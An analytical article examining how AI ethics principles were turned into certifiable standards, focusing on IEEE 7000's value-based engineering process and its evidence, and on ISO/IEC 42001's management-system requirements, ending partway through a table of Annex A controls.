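# How Much Is Lost When Ethical Guidance Becomes a Certifiable Engineering Standard

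## From ethics recommendations to certificates: the background

An AI ethics standard is a technical document in which a standards body sets requirements for organisations or AI systems, in terms an outsider can check. Such standards grew out of statements of principle, under which developers were supposed to respect values like fairness, privacy and accountability, but nobody had the job of checking that they did. Between 2016 and 2026, the large standards bodies turned part of that advice into numbered clauses. A company can now hire an auditor to assess it against some of these standards and, if it passes, show its customers a certificate.

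Two standards are central to this subject. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a worldwide professional association, publishes IEEE 7000, which sets out steps for a design team to work ethical values into a system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, publish ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation governs the AI it provides, develops or uses. People disagree about how much of the original ethics was lost in writing these standards, and much of the disagreement rests on how standards bodies write and what a certificate covers.

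### How a standard gets written

ISO/IEC's drafting rules (2021) define a standard as a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results" for repeated use. ISO tells its standards writers that obeying the law is mandatory but using an ISO standard is voluntary. That changes when a law or contract refers to the standard. For instance, a buyer can make it a condition of purchase, which leaves the supplier little choice.

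ISO/IEC (2026) set out the route to a published standard. A national body, or one of a few other authorised proposers, suggests a project. The committee takes it on if two-thirds of the voting P-members (national bodies that take an active part in the committee) agree and at least four or five P-members, depending on the committee's size, promise to send experts. The experts then write a working draft. National bodies pick them, but they act in a personal capacity and do not represent their country. The national bodies then comment on one or more committee drafts until the chair judges that there is consensus. Two formal ballots follow, lasting twelve weeks for the enquiry draft and six for the final draft. A committee can skip the final ballot if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes.

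To pass either ballot, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. If thirty P-members and ten other national bodies vote, it needs at least twenty yes votes from the P-members and can receive at most ten no votes overall. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count, so a country that objects to a draft on moral grounds has to express its objection in technical terms.

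ISO/IEC describe consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from "any important part of the concerned interests", so it does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests those are, and even sustained opposition is not a veto. Outside organisations with liaison status can comment and send people to the working groups, but they cannot vote. These rules may hardly matter for a standard on electrical connectors, but they matter more when the subject is ethics and most of the people affected are absent from the discussions.

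At IEEE, by contrast, volunteers draft the text, a group of individuals votes on it, and a standards board gives final approval. The front matter of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of IEEE 7000, includes a notice that IEEE does not independently verify the soundness of the judgments in its standards. The text's authority comes from the procedure and the people who took part.

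### "Shall", "should" and the notes at the back

The verbs in a standard show which provisions are binding. A requirement uses "shall". ISO/IEC define a requirement as an expression of "objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled", and anyone who claims to conform must meet it without deviation. A recommendation uses "should" and suggests a suitable course of action without ruling out others. Informative text, which includes notes and many annexes, helps the reader understand or use the document.

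A hypothetical standard for hiring tools might say, "The organisation shall keep a record of complaints from applicants." A company without such a record would not conform. If the next clause said, "The organisation should publish the record," a company could conform without publishing it. A note on why applicants tend to complain would be informative text, which may be the most useful part of the page but imposes no obligation. Drafters may not use "must" for a requirement, because ISO and IEC reserve that word for constraints from outside the document, such as the need for earthquake-resistant buildings in Japan. KAN, a German commission that looks after occupational safety in standards, warned in KANBrief (2015) that a careless choice of verb gives users unintended room for interpretation.

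The word "verifiable" in the definition causes difficulty for ethics. ISO and IEC allow only requirements that somebody can verify, and they forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because these are subjective. They also forbid requirements on a product's reliability or lifetime if no known test can confirm the claim in a reasonably short time, and they do not accept a manufacturer's guarantee as a substitute.

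"The system shall be fair" has the same defect as "sufficiently strong". A committee that wants fairness in its text can pick something measurable, such as the gap in error rates between two groups of applicants, and then argue about how large a gap to permit. It can also require a documented activity, such as "the organisation shall assess the system for unfair effects and document the result". An auditor can verify that the document exists, but it is harder to verify that the assessment was any good. Or the committee can leave fairness in a recommendation or an annex. IEEE drafted IEEE 7000 under its own editorial rules, which also distinguish "shall" from "should". All ten of the standard's annexes are informative, including those on typical ethical values and ethical theories.

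### What a certificate covers

Some standards, called product standards, specify the properties of a product. Using a table as an example, ISO/IEC explain that a standard could require four wooden legs, but that it is better to require the table to pass stated tests of stability and strength, which leaves makers free to find new ways of building it.

IEEE 7000 is a process standard, which means it specifies the steps people take but not the properties of the result. Its drafters acknowledge that using it "cannot guarantee that the system as designed and subsequently built is ethical", because the outcome depends on the moral abilities and choices of the people who use the standard and on the commitment of their organisation.

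A management system standard specifies the processes by which a whole organisation sets policy, handles risk, checks itself and improves. ISO's *Annex SL* (2021) prescribes the same structure for all of these standards, including identical clause numbers and shared text. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore looks a lot like ISO 9001, the quality management standard to which many factories are certified.

Suppose a furniture factory has such a certificate. An auditor has visited, read the quality policy, sampled inspection records, traced a few complaints from arrival to remedy and talked to people on the shop floor, but has not loaded a table until it broke. If the factory and its customers have agreed on cheap tables that hold forty kilograms, and the factory reliably makes them, the certificate is valid. An uncertified rival may make a table that holds twice as much. Certifiers recognise this difference,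 and under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, a factory may not put the certification mark on its products or their packaging. Similarly, a company can hold an accurate certificate for its AI management system and still sell a bad model.

Under ISO and IEC's own drafting rules, standards should usually specify tests on the finished product and leave out requirements on manufacturing. Some products, such as pressure vessels, are exceptions because the manufacturing process itself needs inspection, and ISO/IEC concede that performance tests can become complicated, costly and slow. The two best-known AI standards are nonetheless about process. That may be a sensible exception, since nobody has an agreed test for "fair" or "accountable", but it may also mean that the standards leave out the hard part, which is defining such tests.

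### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

Conformity assessment means checking that something meets specified requirements. The maker, a customer or an independent third party can do it. Certification is conformity assessment by a third party that states the result in writing. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) trace the idea back to twelfth-century craft guilds, where membership was evidence of a craftsman's skill, in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*. In the regulated fields they study, an authority makes the rules, an independent body determines whether a system complies, and standards give guidance on how to demonstrate compliance. They add that regulators never use many of the existing standards.

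Certification of a management system starts with a standard and its requirements. An auditor compares the organisation's documents and practice with those requirements, and records a major or minor nonconformity wherever the organisation fails to meet one. The auditor works for a certification body, such as BSI in Britain, which decides whether to issue the certificate. An accreditation body, UKAS in Britain, examines the certification body and formally recognises that it is competent to certify against particular standards, but does not judge the work of the organisations it certifies. A certification body can also operate without accreditation, and its certificates may look much the same on a company's website.

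All these parties read the same text for different purposes, which is one reason ISO and IEC have separate guidance on writing documents fit for conformity assessment. CEN-CENELEC's *FprEN ISO 17007* (2026), the European edition of that guidance, lists standards writers, accreditation bodies, regulators, purchasers and consumer groups among its intended users.

### From principles to certificates, 2016 to 2026

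In 2016, the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, a volunteer programme, published a first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long collection of principles and recommendations. A second draft followed in 2017 and a full first edition in 2019. Many other organisations published their own principles, including Google and SAP in 2018, as well as Amnesty International, the European Commission and a group in Beijing.

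Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of AI*, reviewed 27 studies of AI ethics and found 21 different principles in them. Transparency came up in 17 studies, privacy in 16, accountability in 15 and fairness in 14, while freedom, solidarity and prosperity came up once each. This common core did not help practitioners much. Khan and colleagues list 15 obstacles to putting ethics into practice, with vague principles and a lack of ethical knowledge among the most significant, and they saw no tools or methods that closed the gap between principle and practice. They also cite a study by McNamara and colleagues in which the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, made no difference to decisions in software development. The review may slightly overstate the difficulties, because its search terms picked out papers that mention barriers, limitations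 or challenges, and 19 of the 27 studies date from 2020.

A customer or regulator who read a company's AI principles could not tell whether the company kept them. When IEEE (2021) launched IEEE 7000, Konstantinos Karachalios, the managing director of its standards association, said that end users "can be unaware of the ethical considerations" around the products they use. Companies that took their principles seriously had trouble showing it, because from outside they looked much like companies that did not. IEEE 7000 states in its introduction that organisations increasingly need to demonstrate responsible behaviour to customers and regulators.

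IEEE opened project P7000 in 2016, the year of the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* (the P marks a standard still in preparation). Its standards board approved the resulting standard on 16 June 2021, and IEEE published it on 15 September, describing it as a complement to its existing ethics certification programme for autonomous and intelligent systems. ISO and IEC adopted the text through a fast-track procedure in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

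ISO/IEC 42001 followed in December 2023. It brought AI into the ordinary certification business, with the same kinds of auditors and certificates that factories had used for decades. In July 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which gave accreditation bodies AI-specific requirements for the organizations that audit and certify AI management systems.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The EU amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, explains that once the EU's Official Journal publishes the reference to such a standard, systems that follow it have a presumption of conformity, which means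 that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

ISO/IEC 42001 did not get that status. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office found in May 2024 that it was not fully aligned with the Act. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote a new standard on quality management, EN 18286, and adopted it on 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it became applicable as a harmonised standard. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, had experts involved in the drafting from the beginning. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC welcomes the standard and praises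 the translation of legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified", which is roughly what people had wanted from standards.

### Four positions

Defenders of IEEE 7000 argue that a disciplined design process, in which a team consults the people affected and records its reasons, can build ethical values into a system. Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 argue that the organisation is the right thing to certify, because its policies and habits shape every system it builds or uses. Critics of certifying ethics at all argue that ethics requires judgement in particular cases, which a list of requirements leaves out. Others would accept certificates only if they were based on tests of how AI systems behave.

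Careful reading can settle some of the disagreement, such as how much of *Ethically Aligned Design* appears in the standards as a requirement and how much only as a note. Who should decide how much fairness or human oversight is enough is a political question, and it is far from obvious that a standards committee is the right body to answer it. A third question, a practical one, is what an auditor can establish from documents, interviews and a short visit. The last is whether certified organisations and their systems behave more safely and, if so, whether they were already safer before they applied. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, so most of the data on this last question come from older certificates, such as those for quality, environmental management and workplace safety.

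## The case that a design process can carry ethics: IEEE 7000

Sarah Spiekermann, who chairs the Institute for Information Systems and Society at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, did much to shape IEEE 7000. She helped start the project, served as vice-chair of its working group and wrote the first draft. In her method, value-based engineering, a team finds out what matters to the people a system will affect and derives the system's requirements from that. She argues that with this method, nobody has to decide in advance which values the design should serve.

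### What lists of principles leave out

Spiekermann (2021), in *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, grants that technology would be a good deal better for people if engineers rigorously applied the five most common principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, accountability and privacy. She calls these "hygiene factors". But she objects that lists of such principles are short and mostly technical, while the values at stake depend on what a system is for.

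She gives the example of two voice assistants. In 2017, when a user told an American Alexa device "I am so sad", it replied "I wish I had arms to cuddle you". An assistant from the Russian company Yandex answered the same words with "No one said life is a fun event". The first reply offers closeness and the second encourages toughness, and children may grow up with either. Neither value is on the usual lists, so a team working from a list would have no particular reason to discuss them.

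Spiekermann also thinks that lists steer people's attention. Students in Vienna analysed a plan to track customers' locations inside a fashion shop as a service for older shoppers. One group, which had read a list of principles that included privacy, named privacy as the most important ethical issue. Another group had no list but went to the shop and talked to elderly customers. This group concluded that the most important thing the system could offer was "helpfulness", and that privacy became secondary for customers once they got real help in return for their data.

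This is weak as an experiment. The groups differed in both the list and the visit, and the visit alone could explain the result. Spiekermann doesn't say how many students or customers took part. Still, it is plausible that people who have just read the word "privacy" will find a privacy problem.

Value sensitive design, an approach from the 1990s, already involved asking the people affected, and researchers have used it in more than 200 case studies. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, praise that work but object that it gives companies no fixed sequence of steps, which makes it hard to trace how a person's concern became a product feature. IEEE 7000 is meant to provide that sequence.

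### How the working group wrote it

The working group started from Spiekermann's textbook *Ethical IT Innovation*. As she recounts in Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022), the members answered two surveys in the first months and decided that the standard should not mainly be about "better AI" or ethical algorithms, because this would have narrowed its purpose too much. IEEE 7000 therefore applies to a food-delivery app as much as to a machine-learning model. The price is that, as ISO/IEC/IEEE state in its scope, it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy. An engineer who wants to know which measure of fairness to use has to look elsewhere. (IEEE assesses AI systems themselves under a separate programme, CertifAIEd.)

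Spiekermann wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017. Four subgroups then worked on the order of the steps, control over data, risk-based design and the ethical foundations. They also had to work out how to explain terms like "virtue" and "personal maxim" to engineers. After case studies on the 2018 draft, the group spent two years revising it and answered more than a thousand comments from three ballots.

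By Spiekermann's count, 154 experts took part at some point, 34 of them as working group members. Seventy-seven people balloted in 2021, and 93% approved the text. The participants were self-selected and included engineers, philosophers, theologians and consultants from several continents. The standard's front matter lists eighteen people, including Spiekermann and Winkler, as both working group members and balloters, so the 93% partly reflects drafters approving their own work.

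### From the shop to a list of values

The process starts with the place where people will use the system. The team writes a concept of operations, a rough description of what the system should do, its parts, its users and the data that flow between them. For the shop, this would cover the app on the customer's phone, the equipment that locates it, the sales staff who respond and the company that stores the data. The team also lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone who can affect the system or be affected by it. These include customers who use the app as well as people who never touch the system, such as a shopper without a smartphone who has to wait while the staff hurry to someone else.

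*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) uses a household robot to explain why context matters. A robot that always tells the truth, which sounds ethical, would give away a dissident hiding in the house if the police of an oppressive regime came to the door and asked. Spiekermann and Winkler want teams to visit the place of use if they can, and to imagine what would happen if the system had a large share of the market.

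Some of the experts in the standards project pointed out that this is awkward for general-purpose technology. A computer vision system might detect cancer or select targets for a drone, and its developers may not know which. Spiekermann and Winkler reply that the analysis should happen, at the latest, when someone trains the system for a known industry or applies it there. That shifts the work from the maker of a general model to the companies that build on it, which know the context better but have less control over the model.

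Next, the team and a broad group of stakeholder representatives look for values. IEEE 7000 gives them three questions, each taken from a tradition in moral philosophy:

- Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences. Which values would the system affect, for better or worse, if very many people used it?
- Virtue ethics is concerned with character. What would long-term use on that scale do to the character of the people affected?
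- Duty ethics is concerned with principles that everyone should follow. Which of the team's own maxims does the system touch that they would want to preserve in society?

In the shop, the team might answer the utilitarian question by listing both the time customers save and the record of where they lingered. The question about character might make somebody ask whether the staff will stop noticing customers who haven't called them. A team member might also hold, as a matter of duty, that nobody should follow an old person around without their knowledge.

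Spiekermann and Winkler raise the objection that all three theories belong to the Western canon. They answer that most traditions have an idea of a virtuous person, such as the *junzi* of Confucian ethics, and that people from different cultures will name different duties. The standard also encourages a fourth question, drawn from the local philosophical or spiritual tradition.

The team groups the long, disorganized list of answers into core values and value qualities. A core value is one that stakeholders bring up repeatedly and usually want for its own sake. Value qualities (IEEE 7000 calls them "value demonstrators") are the ways a core value shows up in practice. In the shop, "helpfulness" has qualities such as quick access to sales staff, better orientation and time saved.

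The features that engineers build are a third category, called value dispositions. In the shop, one could be a big green button in the app that summons an assistant. The terms come from the German philosopher Max Scheler. They are useful because they distinguish the button, which engineers can build, from the helpfulness, which a customer experiences only if an assistant comes.

Stakeholders rarely describe a core value completely. They may say they don't want the shop to sell their data, but not think of a right to take the data with them. The team therefore completes each group from the law and the philosophical literature. For privacy in Europe, that mainly means the General Data Protection Regulation.

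### Ranking the values

Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. The standard gives seven criteria:

1. Stakeholders think that the system will do society good and cause no needless harm.
2. The organisation does not use people merely as a means.
3. Its leaders can answer for the ranking by their own maxims.
4. The ranking respects any ethical principles that the organisation has already stated.
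5. The organisation can commit itself to the ranking in its business mission.
6. The system preserves the environment as far as possible.
7. The organisation considers existing ethical guidelines.

At this point, the team returns to the published lists to check the values it has already found. This matters in the shop because the customers put helpfulness above privacy. In a 2021 article, Spiekermann says that comparing the ranking with law and human rights ensures that privacy ends up first. A year later, Spiekermann and Winkler say more cautiously that privacy might come first, or at least rank high enough for the system to comply with such outside expectations.

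The process therefore leaves the answer open in advance, except where the law fixes it. An organisation can consider a guideline and decide against it, and its executives may judge themselves leniently on whether it uses people "merely" as a means. The ranking can also lead to a decision not to build the system at all, which Spiekermann and Winkler regard as an important possible outcome.

### From values to requirements

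For each pair of core value and value quality, the team writes at least one ethical value requirement (EVR), a technical or organisational requirement that serves the value. Spiekermann and Winkler's example of an EVR for privacy and its quality of informed consent is that users can consent easily and that the information is instantly accessible and comprehensible to laypeople. They recommend adding a testable threshold.

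Spiekermann and Winkler give no threshold for the shop, so this one is invented: nine out of ten customers over seventy can say, after half a minute with the consent screen, what the shop records and how to switch the recording off. Anyone can check this by testing some customers, which avoids the difficulty standards writers have with phrases like "sufficiently strong". But the shop's own team chose nine out of ten and could have chosen six. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that unless organisations agree minimum levels with their stakeholders, some will do as little as many European companies do about informed consent today.

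An EVR can then take one of several routes. Some need only a decision by management. For example, the help button is useless if nobody is free to answer it, so the shop has to employ enough staff. Others go through a risk-based design process, in which the team lists the threats that could prevent the system from meeting the EVR and designs a control for each one. Each control becomes a system requirement.

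Where a failure could do serious damage, for example to health or security, the team also asks what would happen to each stakeholder if the system failed to meet the EVR, judges which threats are realistic, picks controls of matching strength and documents the remaining risk. Spiekermann thinks this would be excessive for a value like compassion or help. For such values, she recommends ordinary prototypes that the team discusses with stakeholders and improves.

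The value register records the whole chain under a numbering system. Two entries for the shop could look like this. The core values and qualities come from Spiekermann and Winkler's articles, and the remaining columns are invented.

| No. | Core value | Value quality | EVR with threshold | Threat | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 | Privacy | Informed consent | Nine in ten customers over seventy can explain what the shop records and how to stop it | Customers tap "accept" to get rid of the screen | "Accept" and "decline" buttons of equal size, and a store map that works without tracking |
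| 2.1.1 | Helpfulness | Quick access to sales staff | An assistant arrives within three minutes in 95% of calls | Too few staff on Saturdays | A staffing plan based on the number of calls |

Someone who wonders two years later why the two buttons are the same size can follow the numbers back to privacy. The register should also list the stakeholders who took part, their disagreements, and the executives and engineers who endorsed the choices. Spiekermann and Winkler contrast this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, where it took months to establish who had decided what. They also expect people to choose more carefully if they have to sign. After the launch, the team keeps checking whether the values appear as planned and adds new problems to the register.

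### The Value Lead and the conditions for the work

A new kind of specialist, the Value Lead, guides the process. The Value Lead needs to know moral philosophy, the details of common principles such as privacy, and enough about system development to talk to engineers. Managers and developers share responsibility for ethics, so IEEE 7000 states that the Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics". Spiekermann and Winkler would prefer the Value Lead to be a permanent member of the team rather than a consultant who leaves after the first release.

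Much depends on the Value Lead's judgement. Stakeholders use different words for the same concern, and the Value Lead decides which belong together. Counting how often people mention a value is one way to find the core values, but Spiekermann and Winkler warn that frequent values can hide more essential ones. They want Value Leads to trust their own sense of relevance and then confirm the result with the stakeholders.

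The introduction to IEEE 7000 names five conditions that an organisation should meet. The organisation should be ready to involve a wide group of stakeholders, have an open and inclusive project culture, be committed to quality, have top management dedicated to ethical values, and set aside enough time and money to define ethical requirements. An organisation that meets all five is already unusual and might build decent systems without a standard.

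### What the Vienna studies measured

Most of the quantitative evidence for the method comes from one project. For *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) asked 71 master's students in information systems to plan one of three products: an app for bike couriers (12 students), a smart teddy bear (24), or the telemedicine system of a real start-up (35, working in 18 teams). After about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, the students drew up a product roadmap, a common planning tool, by thinking about technology, competitors and the presumed needs of users.

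The second task came several weeks later. After six hours of lectures on the three ethical theories, the same students analysed the same product again, using questions based on those theories. Bednar and Spiekermann counted each idea only the first time a student mentioned it, so ideas from the roadmap did not count again for the ethical analysis.

| Average per student or team | Product roadmap | Ethical analysis |
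|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ideas related to values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Classes of value covered | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Originality of value ideas (0 to 1) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |

The originality score is one minus the average share of participants who had the same idea. If a student has two ideas, one shared by 80% of the group and the other by 20%, the score is 0.5. On average, an idea from the roadmap occurred to 70% of participants, and an idea from the ethical analysis occurred to 40%.

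The differences are large, but the comparison favours the ethical analysis. Students were asked about harms in the ethical analysis but not in the roadmap task. They always did the ethical analysis second, when they knew the product better, and they answered three separate questions for it. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge the fixed order and advise caution with the statistics. Their counting rule works against the ethical analysis, because it excluded every value that a student had already put on the roadmap.

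The result shows that people think of harms when asked about them, and companies that plan only with roadmaps ought to take that seriously. It doesn't show that people needed the moral theories to do so. To show that, the study would have needed a third group that was asked only a plain question, such as "Who could this hurt, and how?"

Later accounts exaggerate some of these figures. Spiekermann and Winkler report that value-based engineering detects ten times as many harms as ordinary development, citing an earlier version of this study. If they mean the ten harms in the table, the comparison figure was zero, so no ratio can be calculated. They also write that "each stakeholder" in three case studies named 16 to 19 values on average. Bednar and Spiekermann's data show averages of 16.1 to 19.4 for the three products, so these stakeholders were almost certainly the students, who worked in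 teams in one of the cases.

*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), by the same authors, examines each ethical analysis separately. Of 1,264 ideas about values, the utilitarian question produced 583, virtue ethics 386 and duty ethics 295. The utilitarian question tended to produce familiar values like health and privacy. The virtue ethics question, about character, uncovered 44 of the 47 virtues, including courage, which a child might lose by always having a digital companion. Duty ethics brought out freedom and equality, although more than half of the students also repeated "privacy" in answer to it.

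This paper also contains the best test of the claim about lists. The students' values covered all eleven themes common to published AI guidelines for all three products, except that nobody mentioned transparency for the teddy bear or environmental sustainability for the telemedicine system. Their values also went far beyond those themes, but only one across all three products was environmental, the greener city that bike couriers might bring. A list with "environment" on it would probably have helped. IEEE 7000 does include the environment among its criteria for ranking values, but the team ranks values only after collecting them and may have missed the environmental ones by then.

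Much may also depend on who serves as Value Lead. Two coders independently sorted the students' ideas into categories, which resembles part of the Value Lead's job. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.69 for the teddy bear and 0.65 for the courier app, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Those scores are respectable, but two Value Leads could well give the same company somewhat different sets of core values.

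This evidence concerns only ideas on paper. Two of the three products were fictitious, and the studies contain no data on how a finished system affected anyone. The researchers were also not neutral. Spiekermann helped write the standard that the studies support, and Winkler, her co-author on the articles about the method, was also in the working group.

### When the business purpose is already fixed

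The telemedicine start-up shows what can happen when the method is applied to a real company. The start-up planned for patients to talk by video to a general practitioner, who would refer them to a specialist from a database of doctors rated by their peers. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the business plan named 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. Stakeholder representatives found 214 possible negative effects and 253 positive ones, from which the researchers distilled 14 core values. (Later articles mention 54 unique violations and 63 positive values, probably because they count each value once.) The stakeholders feared that ratings would lead to rivalry and dishonesty among doctors, and that patients would lie on video to get a quick sick note.

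The researchers recommended a different product, a platform where doctors would help each other with difficult cases. Its highest value would be knowledge, and the database of specialists would grow out of that community. The CEO preferred to put equality first, with a help desk that would refer any patient to a good specialist regardless of money or insurance. He did not want to hear that rivalry and distrust could undermine his idea. He then lost another year in talks with doctors' associations, which declined to cooperate, and eventually dropped the ranking of doctors.

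Spiekermann and Winkler present this as a warning that the company ignored, and the stakeholders do seem to have foreseen the trouble, although the article doesn't say why the associations declined. But the process had little effect on the design when it mattered. An obvious objection to IEEE 7000 is that a team can do everything properly and management can still carry on as before.

The authors largely concede the point. They think the CEO was briefed too late, a year into the project, and recommend starting before the business model is settled. For existing products, they think the method suits companies that are ready to invest heavily or are in enough ethical trouble to turn the business around. As a safeguard, the standard requires executives to endorse the ranking openly, and the project's experts recommended that executives not push it through without the stakeholders' consent.

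In a second case with a similar result, Spiekermann interviewed the chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, after a trial of the method. The officer described an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and said he would "definitely use it again", because it put stakeholders' values ahead of the founders' mentality. His approval is encouraging, but he is one person, and he was talking to the inventor of the method. A change of that size is also much easier to accept for a new product than for one with paying customers.

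That leaves out most of the systems people worry about, which already exist and make money. The standard has no enforcement mechanism. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), which compares several frameworks, says that IEEE 7000 and other voluntary schemes offer rich design guidance but may do little about systemic risks at scale without enforcement.

### When suppliers refuse access

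Few companies build a whole system themselves. The telemedicine start-up planned to buy its video service and store health data in another company's cloud. If hackers broke into that cloud, patients would blame the start-up, however well it had secured its own part. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore want the analysis to include at least all direct suppliers, especially any that handle personal data. For the shop, the analysis would have to include the company that stores the location data.

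Suppliers may not let anyone inspect their systems. Spiekermann and Winkler note that less than 30% of today's software is custom-built, and that the ready-made parts are often proprietary. Even with access, engineers may lack the time or knowledge to understand them. A cloud provider with thousands of customers has little reason to open its systems to a small start-up, and some suppliers expect personal data as part of the deal.

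According to the version of the 2022 article published in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, IEEE 7000 requires partners who will give "secure appropriate access" to their systems for transparency. A company that can't find such partners may have to give up a preferred supplier or build the component itself. A large firm can do that, but a small one may be unable to meet the standard with the suppliers it can afford. A company that builds its product on another firm's AI model will often be in the same position.

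### Use outside Vienna since 2023

Companies have begun to use the standard, but the evidence so far is mostly testimonials. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, Svenja Schröder of the Austrian consultancy msg Plaut describes workshops for the country's largest private education provider, which is getting a new business management system with an AI assistant. She says the workshops identified risks early and built trust, including with the works council, and that the client valued having a place to voice its worries. The interview includes no measurements or comparison with another method, and the system was still in development.

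Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann (2025) published interviews about early adoption of the standard in IEEE Software. The interviews are closer to outside evidence, but Bohr seems to be the Barbara Bohr who is listed in the standard as a member of its working group.

*The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applies value-based engineering to conversations with a career-counselling chatbot to identify the values that matter there and how the chatbot undermined them. So the method can help diagnose an existing system. It remains unclear whether a chatbot designed with IEEE 7000 from the start would have had fewer such faults, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of finished systems built with and without the standard.

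Spiekermann and Winkler doubt that anyone could settle it with numbers. One user may appreciate the privacy a system offers while another doesn't notice it, so they recommend collecting users' stories and experiences. They argue that one can, however, verify the engineers' effort, with the value register as proof of their intentions. They suggest counting how many core values a design addresses and deriving a level of "ethical maturity" from the count. By this measure, a team that dealt superficially with all fourteen of the telemedicine system's core values would score higher than one that dealt properly with five.

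## The case for certifying the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

A team that uses IEEE 7000 works on one system at a time and keeps a value register for that system. A bank that runs two hundred AI models and changes half of them every month would need many registers. People who favour ISO/IEC 42001 would rather examine the bank itself, to see whether it identifies the risks of its AI, acts on them and later checks whether that worked.

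### Why certify the organisation

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, drafted ISO/IEC 42001, whose full title is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). The subcommittee points out in the introduction that some AI systems keep learning and change their behaviour during use. It also thinks the right amount of control depends on what an organisation uses AI for, so the standard lets each organisation match its controls to its risks.

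Systems that don't learn during use can change quickly too. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, describes how providers update a model and its safety layers after release, while the companies that build on it change its instructions and the documents it draws on. The system a regulator inspects may differ from the one running a week later. The certification body DNV adds in *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance* that nobody can predict every outcome at the design stage.

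If the system keeps changing, the organisation around it may be a steadier thing to assess. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, explains that ISO/IEC 42001 requires policy, roles and risk controls instead of assessing a single tool. Before the standard existed, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) made a similar argument in *AI Certification*. They recommended that certificates emphasise matters of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and that certifiers adjust the technical criteria as AI changes.

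Rapid change is a good reason to avoid product rules that fix a system's design, but a weaker reason to avoid rules that require testing. A rule that prescribed a particular training dataset would soon be out of date, while a test of how a system behaves can be repeated on every new version.

DNV, which sells these certificates, also promises more than the drafters do. It writes that a well-run management system "will ensure integrity, privacy and ethical use of data", while ISO/IEC says only that an organisation that conforms "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability".

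### How the management system works

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is the same text, which India adopted without changes. Its main requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 and follow the plan-do-check-act cycle, in which an organisation plans an activity, carries it out, checks the result and corrects what went wrong.

Under clause 4, the organisation identifies the people and bodies with an interest in its AI and what they expect, and sets the boundaries of the management system. Under clause 5, its top management establishes an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, and clauses 7 and 8 cover putting the plans into practice, from finding competent staff to carrying out the assessments. Under clause 9, the organisation monitors its performance, conducts internal audits and has top management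 review the results. Under clause 10, it corrects nonconformities and deals with their causes.

Most of the AI-specific parts start in clause 6. The organisation first sets risk criteria, which distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then identifies risks that affect its AI objectives, estimates how likely they are, and considers their consequences for itself, individuals and society. It compares the risk levels with its criteria and decides which risks to deal with first. The method has to be consistent enough that repeated assessments give comparable results.

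In a separate AI system impact assessment, the organisation works out how the deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse of a system could affect individuals, groups and societies. A company might record discrimination in its risk assessment mainly as a possible lawsuit, but its impact assessment must also record the harm to applicants who never get an interview. The organisation must then consider these results in its risk assessment, although it can still accept the risk.

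Clause 6.1.4 does not limit the impact assessment to systems with a high potential impact, although *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes it that way. Annex B does suggest that organisations define the circumstances in which they carry out an assessment, which may have much the same effect in practice.

For each risk it wants to reduce, the organisation chooses controls, which are measures that modify the risk. It then checks them against the 38 controls in Annex A to make sure it has not left out a necessary one.

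| Group in Annex A | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess and document effects on individuals and groups |
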